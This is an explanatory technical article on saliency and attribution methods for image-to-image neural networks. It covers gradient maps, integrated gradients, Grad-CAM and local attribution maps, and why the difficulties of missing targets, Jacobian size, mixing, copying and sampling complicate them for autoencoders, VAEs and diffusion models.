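# Saliency and feature attribution for image-to-image generative models: why methods built for image classifiers do not carry over, and what is used instead

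## What is a saliency map, and what is an image-to-image model?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array that scores each cell of a neural network's input for its importance to some chosen quantity. A cell is one position in the input grid, such as a pixel in a photograph or a grid point in a physical field like sea temperature. Researchers first developed these maps for image classifiers, which take an image and return one number per class. An image-to-image model takes an image and returns another image, such as the same photograph with noise removed. Saliency maps are harder to define for such a model because its output has no single number that is the obvious one to explain.

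### Saliency maps for a classifier

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed saliency maps for a classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The classifier gave each photograph one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, turned the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A saliency map explains one of these numbers, called the target score. The paper used the score before the softmax, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

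Their method, the gradient map, starts from a simple case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image $x$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of input cell $i$. The map measures how fast the score changes when one cell changes very slightly and all others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes every derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. In a 2013 localisation contest, their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9%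 for the winner, though their network was trained only on class labels.

Gradients fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ its derivative is zero, so the gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any feature. For photographs they chose a black image. The method moves from baseline to input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

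$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This measures how much of the change in score between baseline and input falls to cell $i$. In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. That is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property known as completeness:

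$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, and they advise users to check the total every time.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Take the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from the economics of cost-sharing, gives each variable one half. Both answers add up correctly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from baseline to input also preserve completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that symmetry singles out the straight-line path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations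 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared, and it supplies sets of axioms that do single out the method. In practice, the baseline matters just as much. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier relied on that pixel being black.

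Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops short of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a grid, and each filter produces a grid of responses, a feature channel. Grad-CAM takes the feature channels $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the target score over the $Z$ positions of each one, and uses the averages as weights:

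$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result shows where the features that raise the score are active. It is coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and has to be enlarged to cover the image. It still located objects better than gradient maps did on the same network, with an error of 56.5% compared with 61.1% when only the top class counted. The target can be any differentiable activation, such as one for a word in a caption, and later attempts to apply the method to image outputs depend on this.

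Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps* that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice. Different saliency methods can also give different maps for the same image. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with 35% probability. The gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. There is no known correct map to compare either one with, which is why testing saliency methods is a separate research topic.

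Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Written as a drop in the target score,

$$M(u) = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x^{(u)}\big)$$

where $x^{(u)}$ is the image with the square at position $u$. The map measures how much the score falls when one patch disappears. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

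Occlusion is the easiest of these methods to understand, but it is slow. Bau says it takes hundreds of runs per image, and adds that the patch's shape and filling are arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a score may fall simply because an altered image is unlike the training images, as one with a grey square may be.

### From an autoencoder to a VAE

An autoencoder is the simplest image-to-image model. Its encoder compresses the image into a short vector, the latent code, and its decoder builds an image from that vector alone. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. Because the code is much smaller than the image, the network cannot copy every pixel and has to represent the image with a few latent variables. This constraint is called the bottleneck.

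The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness to the middle of this process. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) and tested it on small images of faces and handwritten digits.

1. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns two numbers for each latent variable $j$: a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$.
2. The model draws a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$.
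3. The decoder turns the latent code $z$ into an output image $\hat{x}$.

The training loss has two parts. With squared error for the first, it reads

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The first part penalises differences between input and output, summed over all cells. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution for $z$ with the standard normal distribution, and it is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. A latent variable in that state is pure noise and carries no information about the image. The two parts therefore conflict, because good reconstruction needs informative codes and the KL part penalises them. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. *Balancing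 reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) relates $\lambda$ to the variance that the model assumes around the decoder's output.

The KL term also lets the decoder generate new images without the encoder. After training, one can draw $z$ from the standard normal distribution and decode it. The resulting images tend to be blurry, because the decoder minimizes squared error by outputting the average of all images compatible with a code.

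The formula in step 2 confines the randomness to $\epsilon$ so that gradients can flow through the mean and the spread to the encoder, as the particle physics paper *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) explains in its account of VAEs. This also helps gradient-based saliency maps, because once $\epsilon$ is fixed, the output is a differentiable function of the input, and every output cell has a derivative with respect to every input cell. A new draw of $\epsilon$ changes the output and may change the map. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero, which means decoding the mean, removes this variation.

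### Denoisers, super-resolution networks, U-Nets and diffusion models

A denoiser can have the same architecture as an autoencoder, but during training it receives a noisy image, and the loss compares its output with the clean version. A super-resolution network returns an image with more pixels than its input, so it must supply detail that the input lacks.

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed the U-Net to label every pixel of a microscope image. The first half of the network shrinks the grid step by step and doubles the number of feature channels each time. The second half enlarges the grid again, and at each size it also receives a copy of the feature channels from the first half. These copies carry fine detail around the narrowest layer through skip connections, which *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) defines as connections that jump over at least one layer. A plain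 autoencoder's decoder receives information about the image only through the latent code, but a U-Net's decoder also receives it through the skip connections, so an explanation of the narrowest layer alone would miss some of that information.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise many times over. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, describe it as a sequence of denoising autoencoders. At step $t$ a network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a noisy image $x_t$ and estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in it, with the loss

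$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

Producing one image can take from 25 to 1,000 such steps, and each step's output feeds the next. To save computation, Rombach and colleagues ran the whole procedure on latent codes. They first trained an autoencoder, in one version with a slight KL penalty like a VAE's, and then trained a U-Net to remove noise from its codes. *MedIL* (2025) describes the same two stages for medical images. A saliency map for such a system can therefore concern the autoencoder, one denoising step or the full chain, which are different functions with different inputs.

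### Receptive fields and channels

How much of the input can affect one output cell at all? The receptive field is the set of input cells that the network's wiring allows to do so. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives every value from the layer before, it is the whole input. In a convolutional network it depends on the filter widths $k_l$ and the strides $s_l$, the stride being the number of cells a filter moves at a time. For $L$ layers in a single chain, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width

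$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Two layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field 5 cells wide. If the first layer has stride 2, the field grows to 7 cells. When several paths lead from input to output, as in a U-Net, and the paths are properly aligned, the network's receptive field is that of the path with the widest field.

The receptive field only sets an outer limit on which input pixels can influence an output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured the gradient of one central output unit with respect to every input pixel, which amounts to a gradient map with that unit as its target score. In a network that labelled street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels across, but the region with noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels wide before training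 and about 150 after. Influence was strongest in the centre and fell off roughly along a bell curve.

The influential region can also differ between pixels of the same output image. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examined a network that smooths photographs. The region stayed small at every smoothing strength for a pixel on a strong edge, but for a pixel away from any edge it grew as the smoothing got stronger, mostly within the object's boundary. The network's connections were the same for all of these pixels, so the receptive field alone could not have predicted the difference.

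*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" to mean the full region that could have an influence, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues mean by it. The paper also describes the projective field, the set of units to which one unit sends its output. This suggests a second kind of map for an image-to-image model, showing which output cells a given input cell affects.

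"Channel" has three senses, and a saliency map may treat each differently. An input channel is one layer of the input grid: red, green or blue in a photograph, or a physical variable such as pressure in a scientific model. A feature channel is the grid of responses that one filter produces inside the network. The first network layer in Zeiler and Fergus's classifier turned 3 input channels into 96 feature channels, each 55 by 55. A latent channel is one layer of a latent code arranged as a grid. Rombach and colleagues use such codes, and shrinking a 256 by 256 pixel image by a factor of 8 per side gives a 32 by 32 grid with a few latent channels. Gradient maps for photographs usually merge the three colours into one value per pixel, which loses little, but merging temperature, pressure and wind would hide which variable mattered.

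### Why anyone wants such maps

The best-documented use of saliency maps is debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and found that several atoms received identical attributions even though their neighbours differed. This happened because the network's architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. An image-to-image model can have similar faults, such as an output cell that is unaffected by an input region that should affect it.

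Saliency maps can also be used to locate anomalies. An autoencoder trained only on normal scans or undamaged parts tends to reconstruct defects badly, so a large reconstruction error can signal a defect. The error is not always largest at the defect, because one odd patch can change the latent code and, through it, distant parts of the output. A saliency map for the error could trace it back to the patch.

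Scientists who run such models on physical grids want to know which locations and variables the model used to reconstruct a value. They want to compare the answer with known physics, so a map that only looks plausible is of little help.

The autoencoders inside image generators are a fourth target. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models, and its decoder produces every finished image, so a defect in the decoder can affect all of their images. The autoencoder is also convenient to study because it runs in a single pass and its ideal output is the input itself.

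## Why can a classifier's method not simply be applied to a model that outputs an image?

Gradient maps and occlusion work on any single number that a network computes, including the value of any cell in an output image, so a saliency map for an image-to-image model is easy to compute. Choosing which number to explain and learning something from the result are harder, for five reasons: the model has no obvious target score; the complete set of influences is very large; a bottleneck mixes information from all over the image; much of the output is close to a copy of the input; and, in a VAE, random sampling can change the map from one run to the next. A model can have some of these problems without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

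All five concern the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output cell with respect to every input cell, computed at one particular input:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Row $i$ is the gradient map for output cell $i$, with its signs. Column $j$ shows how every output cell responds to a small change in input cell $j$. If someone condenses the output image into a single score $s$, the chain rule gives the gradient map for that score as a weighted sum of rows:

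$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial y_i}\,J_{ij}$$

Choosing a target score therefore means choosing how much weight each row gets.

### No target score

A classifier also has many outputs, often 1,000, but its user knows which one to ask about, usually the correct class or the most probable one. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask about either probability, or about the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. Crabbé and van der Schaar see no principled way to pick an output when there are no labels.

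For VAEs, Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, trace the problem to the lack of known classes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, write that classifier methods "cannot be trivially extended" to such models. Both groups took their target scores from the latent code instead of the output image. Latent variables have no agreed meaning. The pixels of an output photograph do, but there is seldom a reason to ask about one pixel rather than the one beside it.

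The saliency map also depends on which part of the output is chosen as the target, so a single map for the whole output can hide differences between parts. In *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues studied two networks that estimate the distance to every pixel of a photograph. They slid a black square across underwater images and recorded how the whole depth map changed. They then compared the saliency map for the full output with maps for parts of it, such as the fish or the most distant water. When they ignored the direction of the change, the average cosine similarity was between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 means two maps have the same pattern. For features that increased the estimated distance, it was only 0.47 to 0.69.

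### Size

One way to avoid choosing a target is to compute the whole Jacobian. If the input and output are both grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, each has 4,096 values, so the Jacobian has 4,096 squared, or about 16.8 million, entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes up 67 megabytes. If they are colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, each has 196,608 values, and the Jacobian has about 39 billion entries and takes up 155 gigabytes. Each backward pass through the network yields one row, so the larger Jacobian needs 196,608 passes. Doubling the side length of both images multiplies the number of entries by 16.

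A classifier's Jacobian can also be large. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review of saliency methods, puts the number of input values for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image at more than 150,000. With 1,000 classes, the Jacobian has about 150 million entries, nine times as many as for the small autoencoder above. This size isn't a problem, because the user wants only the row for one class and never computes the other 999.

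Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, formed full Jacobians, despite their size, for two diffusion models that work on latent codes of 4,096 and 16,384 values. Using latent codes keeps the matrices small. The first model generates faces of 256 by 256 pixels, and a Jacobian between pixels would have had over 2,000 times as many entries. However, the Jacobian between latent codes leaves out the autoencoder that converts them to pixels.

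Fischer and colleagues define their attribution with four indices, two for the input position and two for the output position. Their images had up to 800,000 pixels, which makes up to 640 billion pairs of input and output pixels. They reduced this to about 156 million by moving the square 8 pixels at a time and shrinking the depth maps to match.

Even when the matrix fits in memory, a person still has to read it. At one second per row, looking through the maps takes more than an hour for the 64 by 64 image and more than two days for the 256 by 256 colour image.

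### Mixing

An autoencoder's decoder works from the latent code alone. If the code has $h$ variables and the image has $n$ cells, the chain rule splits the Jacobian into two factors:

$$J = J_D\,J_E$$

Here $J_E$ is the encoder's Jacobian, with $h$ rows and $n$ columns, and $J_D$ is the decoder's, with $n$ rows and $h$ columns. *Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues, 2020) derives this product for networks built from linear layers and piecewise-linear activations such as the rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear map plus a constant in each. The Jacobian at an image therefore describes the network only within that image's region. A larger change to the image can move it into another region, where an entry that was zero may no longer be zero.

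The product also limits the rank of the Jacobian to at most $h$. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With 128 latent variables, all 4,096 gradient maps of the small image are weighted sums of the same 128 patterns, the rows of $J_E$. Storing the two factors takes much less memory than storing the full matrix. For the 256 by 256 colour image, they have about 50 million entries in total instead of 39 billion. Computing $J_E$ takes 128 backward passes through the encoder, and computing the other factor takes 128 forward passes of derivatives through the decoder. A U-Net generally does not allow this saving because of its skip connections.

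The shared patterns are a problem for anyone reading a saliency map. If one latent variable depends on the whole image and affects the whole output, the architecture connects every input cell to every output cell. Whether a connection has any effect depends on the model's weights and activations.

### An autoencoder with four cells

A linear autoencoder with four cells and two latent variables is small enough to check by hand. Its encoder computes

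$$z_1 = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4}{2}$$

and its decoder computes

$$y_1 = y_2 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{2}, \qquad y_3 = y_4 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{2}$$

For the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ the latent code is $(4, 2)$ and the output is $(3, 3, 1, 1)$. Both latent variables read all four input cells, and both affect all four output cells. Substituting the encoder into the decoder gives a simpler picture:

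$$y_1 = y_2 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}, \qquad y_3 = y_4 = \frac{x_3+x_4}{2}$$

The model averages each pair of neighbours, and the two halves of the image have no influence on each other. The Jacobian shows how this comes about. Each latent variable contributes one matrix, and the Jacobian is their sum:

$$J = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

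The first matrix is the contribution from $z_1$ and the second is the contribution from $z_2$. The two add up within each half of the image and cancel between the halves. If we kept only $z_1$, every entry would be 1/4, and we would wrongly conclude that every cell in the model influences every other equally, when this holds only for the path through $z_1$.

The latent variables are also partly a matter of choice. If the latent code is $u_1 = (x_1+x_2)/2$ and $u_2 = (x_3+x_4)/2$, and the decoder copies $u_1$ into the first two outputs and $u_2$ into the last two, the model has the same Jacobian, but neither variable depends on the whole image. *PCAE* (2026) restates the general rule that any invertible remixing of a linear autoencoder's optimal latent code gives another optimal autoencoder, provided that the decoder undoes the remixing. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019) shows that such a change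 also leaves a linear VAE's average output the same. However, the KL penalty differs between the codes, and at the best solution only the order of the variables is left undetermined.

Adding up all the output cells gives a single target score, but the derivatives of that score can be identical for models that use their inputs very differently. In the four-cell model, the sum of the outputs equals the sum of the inputs, so its derivative is 1 for every input cell. With $z_1$ alone, each input cell also gets a total of 1, from four entries of 1/4. A model that copied every cell perfectly would give 1 everywhere too.

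Another option is to weight each output by its own value, as Crabbé and van der Schaar do with latent variables. In the four-cell model, the gradient map for this score is $(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)$, which is the output image itself.

Real networks can come close to the uniform case. On ordinary images, Mahajan and colleagues found that each row of their smaller model's Jacobian typically summed to about 0.97 within a channel. They summed over inputs rather than outputs, but the two sums are equal for an ideal denoiser, whose Jacobian is symmetric. The sums fell to about half where the model was reproducing memorised training images, so even a plain sum can sometimes be informative.

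### Does every input cell influence every output cell?

A fully connected bottleneck connects every output to every input, but this does not guarantee that every output depends on every input. The four-cell model has these connections, yet half of the entries in its Jacobian are zero because contributions along different paths cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but near cancellation is possible, and knowing the connections is not enough to rule it out.

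In a shallow convolutional network, each output cell depends on only a small part of the input. Five layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field 11 cells wide, so on a 64 by 64 image each output cell can depend on at most 121 of the 4,096 input cells, or about 3%. The other input cells have exactly zero influence on it, regardless of training.

Most trained networks lie somewhere in between. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the output pixels of a denoiser for 32-by-32-pixel photographs responded to each input pixel, averaging absolute gradients over 1,000 noisy images at each noise level. At every noise level, most of the total gradient fell within a 15-by-15 square around the output pixel. Capturing half of it took a 3-by-3 square when the noise was very weak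 (a spread of 0.03) and a 13-by-13 square at a spread of 30. They report consistent results for four architectures, including two transformers, which allow any part of an image to affect any other part.

The trained networks' locality seems odd at first, because a denoiser that exactly minimised the training loss would respond to every pixel. Its output would be an average of all the training images, weighted by how well each whole image matches the noisy input.

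In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared deep denoisers with the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional wiring, and found similar patterns of locality. They conclude that the locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images. On specialised datasets the patterns were drastically different.

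The linear case has a simple formula. Suppose the images follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, and the noise has spread $\sigma$. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the Jacobian of the optimal denoiser as

$$J = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula contains only the data and the noise level. So a long-range entry in a real model's Jacobian may reflect long-range correlations in its training data, and someone who finds one should not put it down to the architecture without checking.

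### Copying

As the noise gets weaker, the Jacobian in that formula approaches the identity matrix, where each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the derivative of an output pixel is 0.37 with respect to its own input and 0.28 with respect to its neighbour. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the derivatives are 0.95 and 0.04. The gradient map for that output is then a single bright dot at the pixel's own position, which is correct but could be predicted without computing it.

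Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, describe the same problem in super-resolution networks. The brightness of an output pixel closely follows the brightness at the same place in the input, and this relation supplies the main gradients. They therefore explain edges and textures instead of brightness.

An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck cannot copy in this way. *Geometry and Generalization* (2021) points out that an autoencoder's Jacobian cannot be the identity, because the autoencoder passes the image through a latent space with far fewer dimensions. At best, the Jacobian acts as the identity on the changes that the decoder can produce. The four-cell model meets this standard, since any input whose two left cells are equal and whose two right cells are equal comes out unchanged.

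The rank of the matrix determines how much copying is possible. If a matrix leaves its own outputs unchanged, its diagonal entries add up to its rank. In the four-cell model they add up to 2, so each cell takes half of its value from itself. With 128 latent variables and 4,096 cells, the average is 128/4,096, or about 3%, so each output cell gets nearly all of its value from other cells, typically ones that resemble it. Copying is therefore mostly an obstacle for denoisers and super-resolution networks. In a strongly compressing autoencoder it becomes local averaging, and the map for one output cell is a blurred spot instead of a dot. In both cases, the informative part of the map is usually further away and can be faint.

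### Sampling

A VAE adds noise to its latent code, with $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$ in the notation of Kingma and Welling. For a fixed draw of $\epsilon$, the Jacobian is

$$J = J_D(z)\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x} + \mathrm{diag}(\epsilon)\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon)$ is a matrix with the random numbers on its diagonal. The noise enters in two places. It moves the point $z$ at which the decoder's derivatives apply, and it multiplies the derivatives of the spread.

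Neither effect occurs if the decoder is linear and the spread does not depend on the image. Adding 0.2 to $z_1$ in the four-cell model raises all four outputs by 0.1 but does not change the Jacobian. If the spread of $z_1$ is instead $x_1/10$, the derivative of every output with respect to $x_1$ rises by 0.05 when $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and falls by 0.05 when $\epsilon_1 = -1$. For $y_3$, this derivative was zero, so it becomes 0.05 in the first case and −0.05 in the second. A map from a single run could therefore show an influence between the two halves that averages to zero over many runs.

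Liu and colleagues draw a latent code in this way before they compute a map for each latent variable. Decoding the mean instead avoids the variation, but the result then describes the model without its noise. Another option is to draw many codes and look at the spread of the maps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov et al., 2021) similarly replaces the single explanation with a distribution of explanations for networks whose weights are random. If the decoder is nonlinear, the average of many maps generally differs from the map at the mean. This is the easiest of the five obstacles to deal with, and a plain autoencoder does not have it.

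### What segmentation and regression share

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it also returns a whole grid. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) contrasts this with the single output value of a classifier. It adds that methods like Grad-CAM require choosing a layer, and that this choice is not obvious either. The classes make it easier to find a target, because a doctor can at least ask about "lesion". The usual solution is to add up the scores for that class over the whole image and take the gradient of the sum. But *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) argues that if a scan shows several lesions, the resulting map does not show which parts of the scan the network used for any particular one.

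The size problem applies fully to segmentation and is worse for medical scans. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) notes that both the input and the output grow when the image is a volume. A scan with 128 cells per side has about 2.1 million cells and 4.4 trillion input-output pairs. Mixing also occurs, as far as the receptive fields allow. Copying matters much less because the input is a brightness and the output is a label. Sampling matters only if the network has a random component. On standards, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) finds that most saliency methods and the tests for them still target image classification.

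Ordinary regression, where a model predicts one quantity such as a person's age, has a target score and only one row in its Jacobian. But it lacks a natural reference value like the zero of a classifier's score, which marks the boundary between two classes. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) therefore want the user to supply the reference, and they advise against using classifier methods on regression models without adapting them.

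This difficulty arises for every output cell of an image-to-image model. Suppose the first two input cells of the four-cell model hold temperatures of 18 and 20 degrees, so that $y_1$ is 19. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 degrees in every cell attributes 9 degrees to the first cell and 10 to the second. With a baseline of 17 degrees, the attributions are 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. Changing only the baseline raises the second cell's share from 53% to 75%.

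## Can one explain a chosen part of the output?

Yes, one can explain a chosen part of the output if one first reduces it to a single number, the target score. One can use different target scores to answer different questions about the same image.

### Four kinds of target score

The simplest target to explain is one output cell, whose gradient map is one row of the Jacobian. The target can also be the sum over a region, whose gradient map is the sum of the rows for its cells. A third option is a feature detector, a formula that measures a pattern in a region, such as an edge. A fourth is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the output is from a reference image. For an autoencoder, the reference image is the input itself.

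The four-cell autoencoder from the previous section shows how much the maps can differ. It averages each pair of neighbours, so the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ gives the output $(3, 3, 1, 1)$.

| Target score | Value | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, $y_2$ | 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Region sum, $y_2 + y_3$ | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Edge detector, $y_2 - y_3$ | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Reconstruction error, $\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$ | 2 | (2, −2, 0, 0) |

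The region sum and the edge detector use the same two output cells. Brightening all four inputs by the same amount raises the sum but doesn't change the edge detector's value, because the entries in the edge detector's map add up to zero. The two maps look the same if only absolute values are plotted. If an input cell raises one output cell and lowers another by the same amount, its entry in the sum's map is zero, even though it affects both.

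The reconstruction error explains the loss and not the image. Its map is zero for the last two cells, although $y_3$ and $y_4$ depend on them, because the model reproduces that half perfectly. If it reproduced the whole image perfectly, the map would be blank. There is a further complication for autoencoders, where the input image appears in the error twice, once as the model's input and once as the reference:

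$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = 2\,(I - J)^{\top}(x - y)$$

If the software treats the reference as a fixed image, the $I$ disappears from this formula. The map for the four-cell model is then zero everywhere, so whether it highlights the first two cells depends on a detail of the code. Defect detection can also start from latent variables, which the next section covers.

Forecasting models avoid this problem because their reference is a later state of the world. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) adds up the absolute differences between a forecast and the actual weather over a chosen volume of atmosphere, and differentiates the sum with respect to the starting conditions. The resulting gradient adds the rows of the Jacobian where the forecast was too high and subtracts them where it was too low. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that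 Vonich and Hakim used gradients through GraphCast, an AI weather model, to find corrections to the starting conditions that cut 10-day forecast errors by 86%.

### Local attribution maps

Gu and Dong developed the feature-detector approach most fully, for super-resolution networks. Their method, the local attribution map or LAM, follows three principles:

- Explain a local patch instead of the whole image, because each part of the output corresponds to its own part of the input.
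- Choose patches that are hard to reconstruct. Flat areas and simple edges are easy for every network and reveal little about the differences between them.
- Explain features instead of pixel values, since the network largely copies brightness from the input.

The detector adds up the changes in brightness within a patch $P$ of 16 by 16 pixels at the centre of the image:

$$D(y) = \sum_{(i,j)\in P} \nabla_{ij}\,y$$

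Here $\nabla_{ij}\,y$ measures how sharply brightness changes at output pixel $(i,j)$. It is computed from neighbouring pixels of the image, not from the network's derivatives. A patch full of edges and texture scores high, and a flat patch scores near zero.

LAM then applies integrated gradients to this score, with a different baseline and a different path. The baseline $x'$ is a blurred copy of the input, which keeps the colours and overall brightness but lacks fine detail. Gu and Dong found a black image unsuitable because it lowers the score by dimming every pixel, and the gradients along the way level off. They also rejected the straight-line path, because mixtures of two images contain artefacts that natural images lack. LAM instead removes the blur gradually:

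$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes x$$

In this formula $\omega(s)$ is a Gaussian blur of width $s$ and $\otimes$ applies it to the image. At $\alpha = 0$ the input has the full blur of width $\sigma$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is sharp. With $F$ for the network, the attribution of input pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LAM}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D(F(\gamma(\alpha)))}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

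The first factor measures how strongly the detector responds to pixel $i$ at a given level of blur. The second measures how fast that pixel changes as the blur lifts. In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sharpen the blurred input in 100 equal steps, a number that Gu and Dong found sufficient.
2. At each step, run the network, compute $D$ on the chosen patch and obtain the gradient with a backward pass.
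3. Multiply each gradient by the change in its pixel during that step, and add up the products.
4. Check the total against the completeness rule, $\sum_i \mathrm{LAM}_i = D(F(x)) - D(F(x'))$.

In Gu and Dong's worked example, the score rose sharply over a short stretch of the path. The pixels also changed fastest there, so that stretch contributed most of the map.

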